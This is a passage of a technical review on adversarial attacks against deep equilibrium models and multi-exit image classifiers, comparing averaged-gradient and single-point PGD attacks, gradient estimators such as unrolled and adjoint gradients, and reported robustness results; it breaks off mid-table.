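*Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues, 2021) also updates the image during the solver run. Each joint iteration applies the layer once to the state, updates the adjoint u once, and shifts the image x along (∂f/∂x)ᵀu. Each gradient therefore comes from an unfinished state at a slightly different image, whereas a gradient ensemble adds up gradients at a single image. On a handwritten digit, 80 joint iterations took 1,401 ms and 20 steps of ordinary PGD took 4,360 ms. The attacks were about equally strong on CIFAR-10, where a PGD-trained model kept 36.2% accuracy against joint solving and 37.4% against PGD under an L2 limit on the perturbation.

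Every change to the image moves the fixed point that z and u are converging toward. Gurumurthy and colleagues report that the joint system often needs 50 to 100 iterations, compared with 10 to 20 for an ordinary equilibrium model. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the image unchanged until the solver stops. Their forward updates never depend on u, so the solver behaves as it would without an attacker, and the attacker can stop updating u at any iteration.

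SHINE reuses B as the simultaneous adjoint does, but it applies the matrix once, at the end. Since −B approximates (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹, the gradient estimate is

−(∂f/∂x)ᵀBᵀ(∂L/∂z)ᵀ

with no backward iterations at all. Ramzi and colleagues wanted faster training, and on CIFAR-10 they cut the backward pass for a batch of 32 images from 210 ms to 16 ms.

They also developed a variant that uses some of the solver's updates to make B accurate in the one direction that the gradient needs. For this variant, they prove convergence to the exact gradient without assuming that the solver covers every direction, although they do assume that the solver converges and that the inverse estimates stay bounded. The variant saves less computation because it requires backpropagation through the layer during the forward solve. An attacker who distrusts the ordinary B could accept that extra computation and use the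 variant instead.

### The unrolled estimator

The unrolled estimator makes no use of B. Starting from ẑₙ = zₙ, it runs k damped iterations,

ẑₙ₊ₜ = (1 − λ)ẑₙ₊ₜ₋₁ + λf(ẑₙ₊ₜ₋₁; x), for t = 1, …, k

and evaluates the loss at the last state, ẑₙ₊ₖ. The damping factor λ sets how far each iteration moves towards the layer's output, and λ = 1 is plain repetition. Backpropagation through these k iterations, with zₙ treated as a constant, gives

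(∂L/∂z) · λ Σₜ Mₖ₋₁ ⋯ Mₜ₊₁ (∂f/∂x)ₜ, where Mₛ = λ(∂f/∂z)ₛ + (1 − λ)I

The sum runs from t = 0 to k − 1. The subscripts on the derivatives show whether they are evaluated at ẑₙ₊ₜ or ẑₙ₊ₛ, and ∂L/∂z is evaluated at ẑₙ₊ₖ. Each term accounts for the effect on the loss of x entering the layer at extra iteration t, which the matrices M propagate through the remaining iterations. Automatic differentiation computes the sum from the k recorded iterations, so an attacker doesn't have to write it out.

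Geng, Zhang and colleagues introduced this estimate, which they called the phantom gradient, in *On Training Implicit Models* (2021) to train equilibrium models with little computation. They always started the calculation at the solver's final state. Yang and colleagues changed only the starting point, so the same calculation gives an estimate at any zₙ.

Geng and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the equilibrium gradient as k grows if the layer is a contraction. A larger k includes more of the series but also makes the matrix products less well conditioned, meaning they stretch some directions far more than others. A smaller λ improves the conditioning and usually slows convergence.

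The scalar model f(z; x) = az + x shows both effects. There the estimate equals

(1 − (1 − λ(1 − a))ᵏ) / (1 − a)

and the exact equilibrium gradient is 1/(1 − a). With k = 5, the values are:

| a | Exact | Estimate, λ = 1 | Estimate, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 4.10 | 2.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.53 |
| −0.9 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

When a is positive, the state approaches its fixed point from one side, and damping slows it down. When a is −0.9, the state alternates between the two sides of the fixed point, and damping with λ = 0.5 removes nearly all of this oscillation. Every estimate in the table has the right sign. But a trained layer mixes many directions with different values of a, and an estimate that shrinks some directions more than others can get signs wrong.

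Geng and colleagues also show that if the estimate's matrix is close enough to the exact one, the estimate has a positive inner product with the exact gradient, so a small step along the estimate increases the loss. This guarantee is weaker for an ℓ∞ attack, because the attacker steps along the signs of the estimate, not along the estimate itself. Suppose the exact gradient is (1, 1, 1) and the estimate is (10, −1, −1). Their inner product is 8, but a small step along the signs (+, −, −) lowers the loss. The guarantee is also about the gradient at a fixed point, so it does not cover an estimate that starts from an early zₙ.

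The unrolled estimator has an advantage over the adjoint whether or not the solver has converged. As Geng and colleagues note, it is the exact gradient of a definite computation, here the k-layer network that starts at the constant zₙ. Treating zₙ as a constant introduces no error at z₀ = 0, which does not depend on the image, and little error near the fixed point of a contraction if k is large enough. The error is largest in between, at states that already depend on the image but have not yet converged.

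### Computing cost

Yang and colleagues report 6,479 ms per batch with the simultaneous adjoint and 5,369 ms with unrolling. Both figures are for attacks on the final state, so they do not measure how long averaging takes.

By a rough count of operations, summing the gradient estimates over all the states adds almost no computation for an attacker who is already running the adjoint. One backward pass through the layer at zₙ, with uₙ as its starting vector, yields both (∂f/∂z)ᵀuₙ and (∂f/∂x)ᵀuₙ. The adjoint uses the first product for its next update, and the second is the gradient estimate.

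Unrolling has to start again at every state. With k = 5, the value Yang and colleagues used in training (with λ = 0.5), each state needs five forward and five backward applications of the layer. At every step of PGD, eight states need 40 in each direction, and 50 states need 250. Computations usually can't be reused between states, because Broyden's method does not produce zₙ₊₁ by simply applying f to zₙ. Unrolling was the faster method at the final state, but it would probably be slower when averaging over many states. An attacker can reduce the computation by unrolling from only a few of them.

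Memory is a smaller concern. Unrolling keeps k applications of the layer in memory, but the attacker can discard them before moving to the next state. The adjoint needs only one in memory at a time.

McCallum and colleagues offer a way to get exact gradients without storing the solver's history. Their solver carries two copies of the state, y and z, and updates them in turn:

yₙ₊₁ = (1 − r)yₙ + r·f(zₙ; x)

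zₙ₊₁ = (1 − r)zₙ + r·f(yₙ₊₁; x)

where r is a relaxation parameter. Someone who knows yₙ₊₁ and zₙ₊₁ can solve the second line for zₙ and then the first for yₙ. The backward pass can thus rebuild every earlier state as it needs it, and memory use stays constant. In a model that uses this solver, an attacker could add a loss at every intermediate state and obtain the exact gradient of the total in one backward pass. McCallum and colleagues built the method for training and did not test attacks. It also does not give exact gradients for a model that runs Broyden's method, because the two solvers pass through different states.

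### The averaged attack

With the simultaneous adjoint, the gradient ensemble of Yang and colleagues is

S = Σₙ (∂f(zₙ; x)/∂x)ᵀuₙ

They describe it as an average but write a plain sum, which makes no difference to a sign step. Inside PGD, with η as the attack's step size, the procedure is:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Set z₀ = 0, u₀ = 0, B₀ = −I and S = 0.
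3. At each solver iteration, run the layer forwards at zₙ and backwards with uₙ. Add (∂f/∂x)ᵀuₙ to S, then compute uₙ₊₁, zₙ₊₁ and Bₙ₊₁.
4. When the solver stops, replace x with Π(x + η · sign(S)).
5. Go back to step 2 with the new image, until the attack has used all its PGD steps.

The unrolled version omits u and runs k damped iterations from zₙ, then backpropagates through them in place of the backward pass in step 3. A single-point attack uses only the estimate from one chosen state. Everything else stays the same, so comparing averaged and single-point attacks can isolate the effect of the choice of states.

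If the model answers from its final state, an attacker might average gradients in the hope that errors in the separate estimates will cancel. The equilibrium gradient is then the natural standard of comparison, as long as the solver converges. If the defender uses an early or averaged readout, the attacker might instead average to find an image that fools many states at once. A direction that differs from the equilibrium gradient may be what fools the earlier states, so the equilibrium gradient is not the natural standard in this case.

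S differs from the exact gradient even when the attack targets the averaged readout. A sum of exact gradients would be the gradient of the total loss, L(z₁, y) + L(z₂, y) + …, in which each state has its own prediction and loss gradient. The averaged readout makes one prediction from the mean state, so its gradient multiplies every state's sensitivity to x by the same loss gradient, evaluated at the mean. The two directions agree when all the states lead to similar predictions, but can differ widely when some of those predictions are right and others wrong.

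### Plain and normalised sums

The longest gradient vectors dominate a plain sum. Suppose the gradients at three states have entries of 5, −1 and −1 for one colour value. The sum is 3, so the attack raises that value, although two of the three gradients point towards lowering it.

With the usual classification loss, this imbalance works against an attacker who has to fool several states. The loss's gradient with respect to the class scores is close to zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near one, and grows to a length of more than one as that probability falls to zero. States that still give confident, correct predictions therefore tend to contribute short gradients, and the average is dominated by the longer gradients of states that the attack has already fooled.

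Numerical errors in B can also produce long vectors. Ramzi and colleagues found that their gradient estimate was occasionally very poor, and that an unusually large norm identified these cases. When the norm was more than 1.3 times that of a simpler estimate, which replaces B with its starting value, they used the simpler estimate instead. They did this for only 2 of 32,000 ImageNet images, but those models had ordinary training, and the estimates came from the end of the solve. A gradient ensemble also includes estimates from early iterations, when B has had little time to improve.

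Dividing each Gₙ by its length before adding would give every state the same weight, so a single huge gradient could not dominate the sum, and states where the attack had not yet succeeded would count as much as those where it had. But if a gradient has almost vanished and only rounding error is left, normalising gives that error the same weight as a full gradient. It also raises the weight of the first few adjoint estimates, which are short because u starts at zero and which are based on the least developed states. Taking the sign of each Gₙ before adding is more drastic, and amounts to a majority vote at every colour value. In the example above, it would lower the value instead of raising it.

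### A linear example

A linear model with two inputs is small enough to compute every gradient exactly. It illustrates when averaging can help to estimate the equilibrium gradient, and it is not evidence about trained networks. Let

zₙ₊₁ = Azₙ + x, with z₀ = 0

and let the loss at state n be w·zₙ. The exact gradient of that loss is

gₙ = w + Aᵀw + (Aᵀ)²w + … + (Aᵀ)ⁿ⁻¹w

and as n grows it approaches the equilibrium gradient (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹w. The simultaneous adjoint gives exactly these vectors if B stays at −I and β = 1. The unrolled estimator does not. In a linear model its result depends on k and λ but not on the starting state, so averaging over states would leave it unchanged.

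In the first example, A rotates vectors by 90° and shrinks them to 0.9 of their length, and w = (1, 0). Each new term in the series is at right angles to the previous one, so gₙ swings around its limit. In the second, A = diag(0.9, 0), which multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9 and erases the second, and w = (1, 1). Now gₙ = (10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), 1), which approaches (10, 1) steadily without overshooting. The table gives the angle between each gradient and the equilibrium gradient.

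| Iterations | Rotation: latest gradient | Rotation: mean so far | Steady: latest gradient | Steady: mean so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42° | 42° | 39° | 39° |
| 2 | 0° | 18° | 22° | 29° |
| 3 | 36° | 3° | 15° | 22° |
| 4 | 0° | 2° | 11° | 18° |
| 5 | 31° | 8° | 8° | 15° |

After five iterations of the rotation, the mean is 8° off and the latest gradient is 31° off. The mean is closer because the errors at the first, third and fifth iterations fall on alternate sides and partly cancel. An attacker who stopped after four iterations would do better with the latest gradient, which is exactly aligned. In the steady case, the latest gradient is closer than the mean at every iteration after the first. The errors there all lie on the same side, so they don't cancel, and the mean still includes the poor early gradients.

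Normalising the five gradients before averaging improves the rotation result only slightly, from 8.4° to 7.6°. It worsens the steady case from 15° to 19°, because the early gradients are both the shortest and the least accurate, and normalising gives them more relative weight.

The advantage of averaging under rotation does not last either. The error of the latest gradient is zero at even iterations and otherwise shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each iteration, while the error of the mean shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. From the 43rd iteration onwards, the latest gradient always has the smaller error. Averaging can therefore help more when the solver stops early than when it runs to convergence.

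The angles also overstate how much the choice of vector matters to an ℓ∞ attack that uses only the gradient's signs. In the rotation example, every gradient and every mean from the second iteration onwards has the signs (+, −), the same as the equilibrium gradient. In the steady example, all the signs are positive throughout. The attacker would therefore take the same step with any of these vectors. In an image with thousands of colour values, however, many gradient entries may be so close to zero that an error of a few degrees changes their signs.

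## Did averaged gradients beat single-point attacks on equilibrium models?

Yang, Pang and Liu compared averaged and single-point attacks on adversarially trained equilibrium models and found that averaging was seldom stronger. On DEQ-Large, which they tested with all three readouts, averaging was stronger only when the defender's prediction was also based on an average of the states. In a 2023 follow-up with Peng Li, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, they searched 144 single-point attacks but tried no averaged ones.

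### Three readouts of one model

The DEQ-Large results below are for the eight-iteration model that Yang, Pang and Liu trained with the unrolled gradient, and its solver converges. The figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Model's readout | Averaged attack | Best single-point attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
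| Final state | 51.52% | 42.67% (gradient at the final state) | Averaging weaker by 8.85 points |
| One early state | 34.20% | 29.38% (gradient at one intermediate state) | Averaging weaker by 4.82 points |
| Average of all states | 47.12% | 49.02% | Averaging stronger by 1.90 points |

The fairest way to rank the three defences is by their accuracy under the strongest attack on each readout. The averaged readout is then the most robust, at 47.12%, and the early readout is by far the least robust, at 29.38%. The early readout had looked like the best of the three, at 54.01%, when PGD followed the equilibrium gradient at the final state. Using only the strongest single-point attack on each readout would have given the correct ranking, but would have overstated the averaged readout's accuracy by 1.90 points.

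### Why the gradient should match the readout

In all three rows, the stronger attack is the one whose gradient corresponds most closely to the model's actual prediction. When a model predicts from its final state, the earlier states matter only through their effect on that state. An attacker who adds the gradients of the earlier states' own losses is partly trying to make those states wrong, which does not itself help the attack.

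The cost of this distraction follows from the sign step. Let g be the gradient of the loss that matters and S the averaged gradient. To first order, one step of size α along the signs of S changes the loss by

α · Σᵢ gᵢ · sign(Sᵢ)

If every sign in S matches g, the loss increases by α·Σ|gᵢ|, the maximum for a step of this size. Let p be the share of Σ|gᵢ| at colour values where S has the wrong sign. The increase is then (1 − 2p) times the maximum. Wrong signs at values that account for 10% of the total reduce the increase by 20%, because changing those values lowers the loss instead of raising it. The other states' gradients most easily reverse the signs of small entries of g, which has little effect on the increase. The reduction becomes serious when those gradients are large and point in different directions from g.

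The situation reverses with the averaged readout. Its prediction comes from the mean of all the states, so each state's sensitivity to the image enters the gradient directly. A single-point attack uses only one state's sensitivity, while the averaged attack includes a term for every state, though not with exactly the weights of the true gradient. An attacker could remove this mismatch by recording the eight solver iterations and backpropagating from the mean. If that attack proved stronger than the averaged one, the 47.12% would fall further, and the stronger attack would again be the one that used a gradient of the model's actual prediction.

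Averaging also has some value as a hedge. On the early readout, it did much better than attacking the final state, which was the wrong state for that readout. The final-state attack left 54.01%, and the averaged attack lowered that figure by about four-fifths as much as the best intermediate gradient did. This comparison is rough because the 54.01% came from the equilibrium gradient, while the other attacks could use different estimates. The hedge would help against a defender who can switch readouts after seeing the image, but a white-box attacker who faces a fixed readout doesn't need it, because they already know which state to attack.

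### Counting wins across models

Yang, Pang and Liu test three kinds of attack on adversarially trained models, using the gradient at the final state, the gradient at one intermediate state, or the average. The averaged attack is strongest in two of nine pairings of model and readout under ten-step PGD, and in one of six under AutoAttack. If all three kinds were equally strong, each would come first in about three of the nine pairings and two of the six, so averaging does slightly worse than an even share in both cases.

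The AutoAttack count deserves less weight than AutoAttack's reputation suggests. AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD, so it should beat the ordinary version. But in the figures that Yang, Li and colleagues quote from the earlier paper, AutoAttack left DEQ-Large 48.37% accurate, while PGD reduced it to 47.12%. The earlier paper attributed this to AutoAttack overfitting to errors in the unrolled gradients. An unrolled gradient is the gradient of a short substitute computation that starts from a solver state, and a more thorough optimiser can keep raising the substitute's loss after the model's own loss has stopped rising. AutoAttack's rankings of gradients may therefore partly reflect how well each substitute continues to match the model under thorough optimisation.

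A model without adversarial training gave the opposite result. Among the attacks that used the simultaneous adjoint, the averaged one was strongest on all three readouts. This matters little for measuring that model's robustness, because PGD on the final state already reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every state.

It does suggest when averaging might help. In that model, an image that fools the final state fools nearly all the others, so the gradients at different states probably share a useful direction. Adding them would strengthen that direction, while errors specific to each estimate would partly cancel. Averaging eight estimates with independent errors of equal size would divide the error by √8, or about 2.8. But each adjoint estimate builds on the last, so their errors are not independent and the real benefit would be smaller. Adversarial training seems to remove the shared direction,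 since attacks on one state of the 50-iteration model mostly failed to transfer to another. When states need different perturbations, summing their gradients produces a compromise between them.

### How firm are the margins?

Yang, Pang and Liu give no error bars, and all these comparisons use one dataset, CIFAR-10. The choice of test images is unlikely to explain the 1.90-point advantage on the averaged readout. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the advantage is 190 images. If exactly one of the two attacks succeeded on each of 1,000 images, and a coin toss decided which, the typical difference would be about 32 images, the square root of 1,000.

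Training a new copy of the model could change the result much more. Yang, Li and colleagues retrained the same kind of model and got 77.89% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 79.67% in the earlier paper. This 1.78-point difference is about as large as the advantage of averaging, though part of it may come from the two figures using different readouts. The 8.85-point deficit on the final readout is much harder to attribute to differences between training runs.

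The results for DEQ-XL, a larger model in the same study, are also uncertain because two tables in the paper list different figures for what appears to be the same test. With only two wins in nine, changing one entry could noticeably alter the tally.

### A search over 144 single-point attacks

The follow-up tested single-point attacks much more thoroughly. Each attack used the unrolled gradient from one solver state. Yang, Li and colleagues tried 144 combinations, covering all eight starting states, every unrolling length k from 1 to 9, and damping factors λ of 0.5 and 1. For each model they report the lowest accuracy under any single combination, which is a milder test than counting an image as robust only if all 144 attacks fail on it.

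The attacks targeted eight models, which combined two kinds of adversarial training with two new defences. At test time, the first defence adjusts the input after every second solver iteration, taking ten small steps that make the current prediction more confident, on the theory that attacked images produce less confident predictions. The second defence computes the training loss at a randomly chosen solver state instead of always at the last one.

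| Added defence | PGD training: final-state attack | PGD training: best of 144 | TRADES training: final-state attack | TRADES training: best of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.55% | 49.45% | 51.92% | 50.46% |
| Input adjustment | 53.01% | 51.62% | 53.74% | 51.41% |
| Random-state loss | 51.05% | 48.18% | 52.67% | 51.10% |
| Both | 54.91% | 49.22% | 56.09% | 55.18% |

The best of the 144 attacks beat the standard final-state attack on every model, by 0.91 to 5.69 points, with a median of about 1.5. Under the best single-point attack, the model with PGD training and both defences was slightly less robust than the undefended model, whereas the final-state attack had suggested that the two defences together raised robust accuracy by more than four points. The gap was wider under AutoAttack, with robust accuracy of 43.79% for the defended model and 47.58% for the undefended one.

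The gap may be partly because the researchers again kept the checkpoint that did best against the standard final-state attack. This choice favours weights that happen to resist that attack in particular.

The undefended model in this table looks far more robust than the early readout of DEQ-Large in the first study, which fell to 29.38%. The follow-up also calls its readout an early state, but it always uses the seventh of the eight states, so its attackers faced something close to the usual final readout.

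### Does the starting state matter much?

On the TRADES model with both defences, the strongest attack started from the third state and unrolled five iterations. Across the four TRADES models, the strongest attacks started between the third and fifth states. The size of the effect is clearest in the best result from each starting state, here with λ = 0.5:

| Starting state | Best k | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
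| 1 | 8 | 55.65% |
| 2 | 7 | 55.54% |
| 3 | 5 | 55.18% |
| 4 | 5 | 55.24% |
| 5 | 5 | 55.53% |
| 6 | 5 | 55.59% |
| 7 | 4 | 55.54% |
| 8 | 5 | 55.68% |

The whole range is half a percentage point. The standard final-state attack left this model 56.09% accurate, and the best attack that also started from the final state left it 55.68% accurate. So 0.41 points of the 0.91-point improvement on this model required no change of state.

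The damping factor mattered more. With λ = 1, the strongest attack left accuracy at 59.14%, almost four points higher than with λ = 0.5. Undamped unrolling worked best with a single iteration at every starting state, as one would expect if undamped iterations overshoot and make longer unrolled gradients less accurate. Yang, Li and colleagues similarly conclude that damping allows more accurate estimates as k grows. Their result for which λ makes the stronger attack is the opposite of the earlier paper's.

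The unrolling length became important under APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. These attacks target the same model and use λ = 0.5:

| Starting state | k | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 55.36% | 56.75% |
| 3 | 5 | 55.18% | 53.29% |
| 3 | 6 | 55.24% | 56.95% |
| 3 | 7 | 55.35% | 57.07% |
| 4 | 5 | 55.24% | 53.38% |
| 5 | 5 | 55.53% | 53.92% |
| 6 | 5 | 55.59% | 53.91% |

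Moving the starting state from the third to the sixth weakens APGD by 0.62 points. Changing k from 5 to 4 weakens it by 3.46 points and makes it worse than ordinary PGD. The model was also trained with five unrolled iterations, which may be why k = 5 gives a stronger attack, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. They show that a better optimiser can produce a worse attack when the substitute computation is unsuitable, which fits the earlier paper's explanation of AutoAttack's weak results.

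The best attack "at" the third state takes its loss from the end of the unrolled computation, five iterations later, so it isn't trying to fool the third state's own prediction. The best k is higher from the first and second states, at 8 and 7, perhaps because the computation needs more iterations from there before it resembles the readout. The strongest attacks from the middle of the solver may therefore use good approximations to the gradient of a nearly final readout. If so, they agree with the DEQ-Large results, where the best attack on the final readout used the final-state gradient.

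In a linear layer, the starting state would not affect the unrolled gradient. If the trained layer is close to linear over the range the solver covers, gradients from different states would be nearly interchangeable, and averaging them would change little. But similar accuracies do not prove that the gradients are similar. Two attacks can each leave 55% of images correctly classified and succeed on different images, in which case an attack using their averaged gradient might behave quite differently from either.

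Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes an attack that averages the gradients from all eight starting states. Running one for each of the 18 combinations of k and λ would have added 18 attacks to the original 144. At each step, an averaged attack would need the same unrolled computations as eight single-point attacks, but only one solver run instead of eight, so the additions would have less than doubled the total computation.

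The follow-up comes closest to averaging in its training objective. Its random-state defence is defined using the perturbation that maximises the expected loss over a uniformly chosen state, and the gradient of that loss is the average of the gradients at each state. The researchers approximate this by sampling states at random, and they use it only to train the model. The defence raised the lowest accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack from 47.58% to 48.09% with PGD training, but lowered it from 50.33% to 49.64% with TRADES. These small, opposite changes provide little evidence about whether averaging would make a better attack.

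### Are the stronger single-point results reliable?

Yang, Li and colleagues also ran the Square attack on 1,000 test images against the TRADES model with both defences. The model still classified about 67% of them correctly, far more than under PGD or APGD, so it does not show the warning sign that exposed the unconverged model in the first study.

A test of the test-time defence reused attack images made for one version of the model against another, to separate the effect of the network's weights from that of the input adjustment. The TRADES model with both defences correctly classified 55.19% of images made for the same weights without the adjustment, and 55.18% of those made with it. Images made for the ordinary TRADES weights were weaker attacks, and the model classified 59.87% of them correctly. An attack thus needs gradients from the right weights, but accounting for the adjustment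 gained almost nothing.

That may be because the adjustment does little to obstruct attacks, or because the attacks did not use the information they needed about it. The unrolling formula includes only ordinary solver iterations and omits the defence's changes to the input. A fully adaptive attacker would also differentiate through those changes. The researchers argue that the usual method for approximating gradients through such a defence is unnecessary here, because the adjustment happens inside the model's forward computation. But that computation can depend on the image in ways that the unrolled gradient leaves out, so the improvement credited to the test-time defence is less certain than the improvement in the attacks.

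### Attacks on later equilibrium models

Later work did not build on the averaged attack. In *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2024) cite both studies by Yang and colleagues but test their defence only with PGD and I-FGSM, a similar attack that starts from the unaltered image instead of a random point nearby. They did not attack intermediate states or use Square or AutoAttack.

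The LyaDEQ model adds a module based on Lyapunov stability, a property of systems that stay near an equilibrium after a small disturbance. A further layer pushes the equilibria of different images apart. The argument for robustness is that a small disturbance to the state will die away. But an adversarial perturbation changes the image, which helps define the equilibrium. Even if the equilibrium is stable when the image is held fixed, changing the image can move it to the wrong place, and the solver can then converge there.

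On CIFAR-10, LyaDEQ classified 87.87% of unaltered images correctly. PGD with a budget of only 2/255 cut this to 45.04%, but quadrupling the budget to 8/255 lowered it only slightly further, to 43.96%. The ordinary equilibrium model's accuracy fell from 33.37% to 11.12% over the same range. Chu and colleagues present LyaDEQ's insensitivity to perturbation size as a strength, but Athalye and colleagues list such insensitivity among the warning signs of gradient obfuscation.

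Another warning sign is that, at 8/255, LyaDEQ combined with TRADES has an accuracy of 72.42% under I-FGSM but 48.33% under PGD. The two attacks use the same step size and number of steps, so the 24-point gap appears to come from their different starting points. Mądry and colleagues found in their experiments that the starting point made little difference to PGD. The large difference here suggests that the gradient at the unaltered image is a poor guide for the attack.

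The attacks were also short, ranging from two steps at the smallest budget to ten at the largest, and each step changed a colour value by 1/255. Basic checks would be to use more steps, try several random starts and run the Square attack. Attacking intermediate states would come after those. Without the basic checks, the results cannot establish how robust the model is, and they contain no evidence about averaging.

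*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) says that earlier robustness tests of equilibrium models relied on approximate gradients, which makes gradient obfuscation hard to rule out, and cites the first study by Yang, Pang and Liu on this point. It also concludes that equilibrium models are not robust without adversarial training or another defence.

Proving robustness without relying on any attack avoids the problem. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses randomised smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If one class wins by a large enough margin, a statistical calculation gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and covers all attacks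 within that distance, including averaged ones.

Smoothing an equilibrium model is slow because each noisy copy needs its own run of the solver. Gao and colleagues start each run from the solution for an earlier noisy copy of the same image, which is usually close to the new solution. Three iterations then do nearly as well as thirty, and the time per CIFAR-10 image falls from 12.89 to 2.55 seconds for their larger model. Reusing solutions makes the predictions depend on one another, so Gao and colleagues recheck a sample with the full solver and lower the guaranteed distance to allow for disagreements.

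Their guarantees use the ℓ2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between two images. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. At the noise level used for their main CIFAR-10 results, their method can guarantee robustness only up to a distance of 1.594, even when every noisy copy receives the same label. The certificates therefore cannot cover the whole ℓ∞ budget that Yang, Pang and Liu used, and they do not show how robust such models are within it.

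Gao and colleagues also attacked their smoothed models, and one of their attacks averages gradients over noisy copies of the image instead of solver states. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, ordinary PGD on the underlying network left the larger model 58% accurate. The averaged attack left it 61% accurate with one noisy copy per step, 54% with eight and 49% with sixteen. A smoothed model's answer depends on many noisy copies, so this average matches the model's readout, as the averaged gradient matched DEQ-Large's averaged readout. On the smaller model, the attack with one noisy copy reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with 45% under ordinary PGD, and sixteen copies lowered it by only one more point.

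## Does attacking several exits or layers at once beat attacking one?

A multi-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, attached to some of its intermediate layers. It outputs the prediction of the first exit whose confidence is high enough, which saves computation on easy images. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) lists phones and satellites among the devices that need such savings.

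A solver that can stop early resembles a multi-exit network, since any of its intermediate states could supply an answer. But each exit in a multi-exit network has its own weights and learns to classify during training. Ordinary backpropagation also gives the exact gradient at every exit, so comparisons between averaged and single-exit attacks avoid the approximate gradients that complicate the results on equilibrium models.

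### Three attacks on a multi-exit network

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, defined three attacks on a network with N exits:

- The single attack raises the loss at one chosen exit.
- The average attack raises the mean of the losses at all N exits, so each step follows the average of their gradients.
- The max-average attack runs the single attack on every exit separately. For each image, it then keeps the result with the highest mean loss over all the exits.

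The max-average attack runs N single-point PGD attacks and then selects among the results, so despite its name it never averages gradients. The average attack needs only one PGD run, because a single backward pass collects the gradients from all the exits.

Hu and colleagues added six early exits to a ResNet-38 and two to a MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. Their networks stop at the first exit where the entropy of the predicted probabilities falls below a threshold. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. They trained three copies of each network, each on images from a different attack: the single attack on the final exit, the average attack or the max-average attack. They tested every copy with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

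| Network | Attack used in training | No attack | Best single attack | Average attack | Max-average attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 | Final exit | 83.74% | 5.58% (exit 2) | 9.14% | 7.15% |
| ResNet-38 | Average | 82.42% | 44.83% (exit 5) | 42.09% | 40.53% |
| ResNet-38 | Max-average | 83.79% | 44.12% (exit 6) | 43.32% | 43.43% |
| MobileNetV2 | Final exit | 85.28% | 37.40% (exit 1) | 35.20% | 36.66% |
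| MobileNetV2 | Average | 82.14% | 49.33% (final exit) | 45.93% | 49.33% |
| MobileNetV2 | Max-average | 84.91% | 46.99% (final exit) | 47.00% | 50.18% |

The average attack beat every single attack on four of the six networks, by 0.80 to 3.40 points. On a fifth, it matched the best single attack to within one image in 10,000. It clearly lost only on the ResNet trained against attacks on its final exit. Without adversarial training, every attack reduced both networks to below 0.4% accuracy, so those results don't show which attack is best.

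The exception arises because images that fool the final exit often fail to fool the early ones, so the early exits of that ResNet saw few images in training that were adversarial for them. An attacker who makes exit 2 confidently wrong ends the computation there, and the better-defended later exits never run. The average attack uses part of its budget on those later exits, which leaves it 3.56 points behind the attack on exit 2. It still exposed most of the weakness without the attacker first finding the weak exit, whereas attacking only the final exit left accuracy at 42.74%.

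On handwritten digits, attacking a single exit was strongest in every case, though usually by about a point or less. So averaging over exits is not reliably better, even when all the gradients are exact.

### Does choosing among single attacks work as well?

The max-average attack was the strongest of the three on only one network, the ResNet trained against the average attack. Every image it returns comes from one of the seven single attacks. An attacker who tried all seven on the actual network and kept any image that worked would therefore leave accuracy at 40.53% or lower, compared with 42.09% for the average attack. Hu and colleagues do not report this stronger attack. It would take seven runs of PGD instead of one, so a fair comparison would give the average attack seven random starts.

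The selection rule can also discard successful perturbations. On the MobileNetV2 trained against the max-average attack, attacking the final exit left 46.99% of images correctly classified, while the max-average attack left 50.18%, even though its candidates included those same perturbations. The rule selects by mean loss, which one exit with a very large loss can dominate even when the network's prediction comes from a different exit.

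With only one step per attack, the max-average attack beat the average attack on all three adversarially trained ResNets, by 0.80 to 2.68 points. The max-average attack could choose from seven directions instead of one. One-step attacks also barely revealed how weak exit 2 was. A single step aimed at it left accuracy at 53.87%, compared with 5.58% after 20 steps.

Hu and colleagues also tried weighting the exits' losses randomly instead of equally, which made the attack 1.0 to 1.5 points weaker on the same three networks.

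They suggest that averaging the losses might "over-smooth" the gradients and remove useful information. Their evidence is that training against the average attack protected slightly less well against that same attack than training against the max-average attack did, by 1.23 points on the ResNet and 1.07 on MobileNetV2, with one trained copy of each. If averaging seriously damaged the gradients, the average attack should also have been weak, but on most of the networks it wasn't.

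None of the three attacks accounts for the exit rule. To fool the network, an attack only has to make the first confident exit misclassify the image, and the later exits don't matter. An attack built for this rule would push one exit towards a confident mistake and keep the earlier exits below their confidence thresholds. The average attack instead tries to make every exit wrong, which is unnecessary.

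### Scoring every exit

*NEO-KD* (2023) evaluates networks in a setting where averaging the attack across exits has a clearer purpose. A device may have to answer at any moment, so the paper measures each exit's accuracy on the whole test set and takes the mean. An attacker who doesn't know when the device will answer needs an image that fools as many exits as possible.

The paper's defence trains each exit to give an attacked image the prediction that neighbouring exits give its clean version. It also trains the exits to favour different wrong classes, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. The table shows the defended networks' mean accuracy over all exits under 50-step PGD.

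| Dataset | Exits | Max-average attack | Average attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
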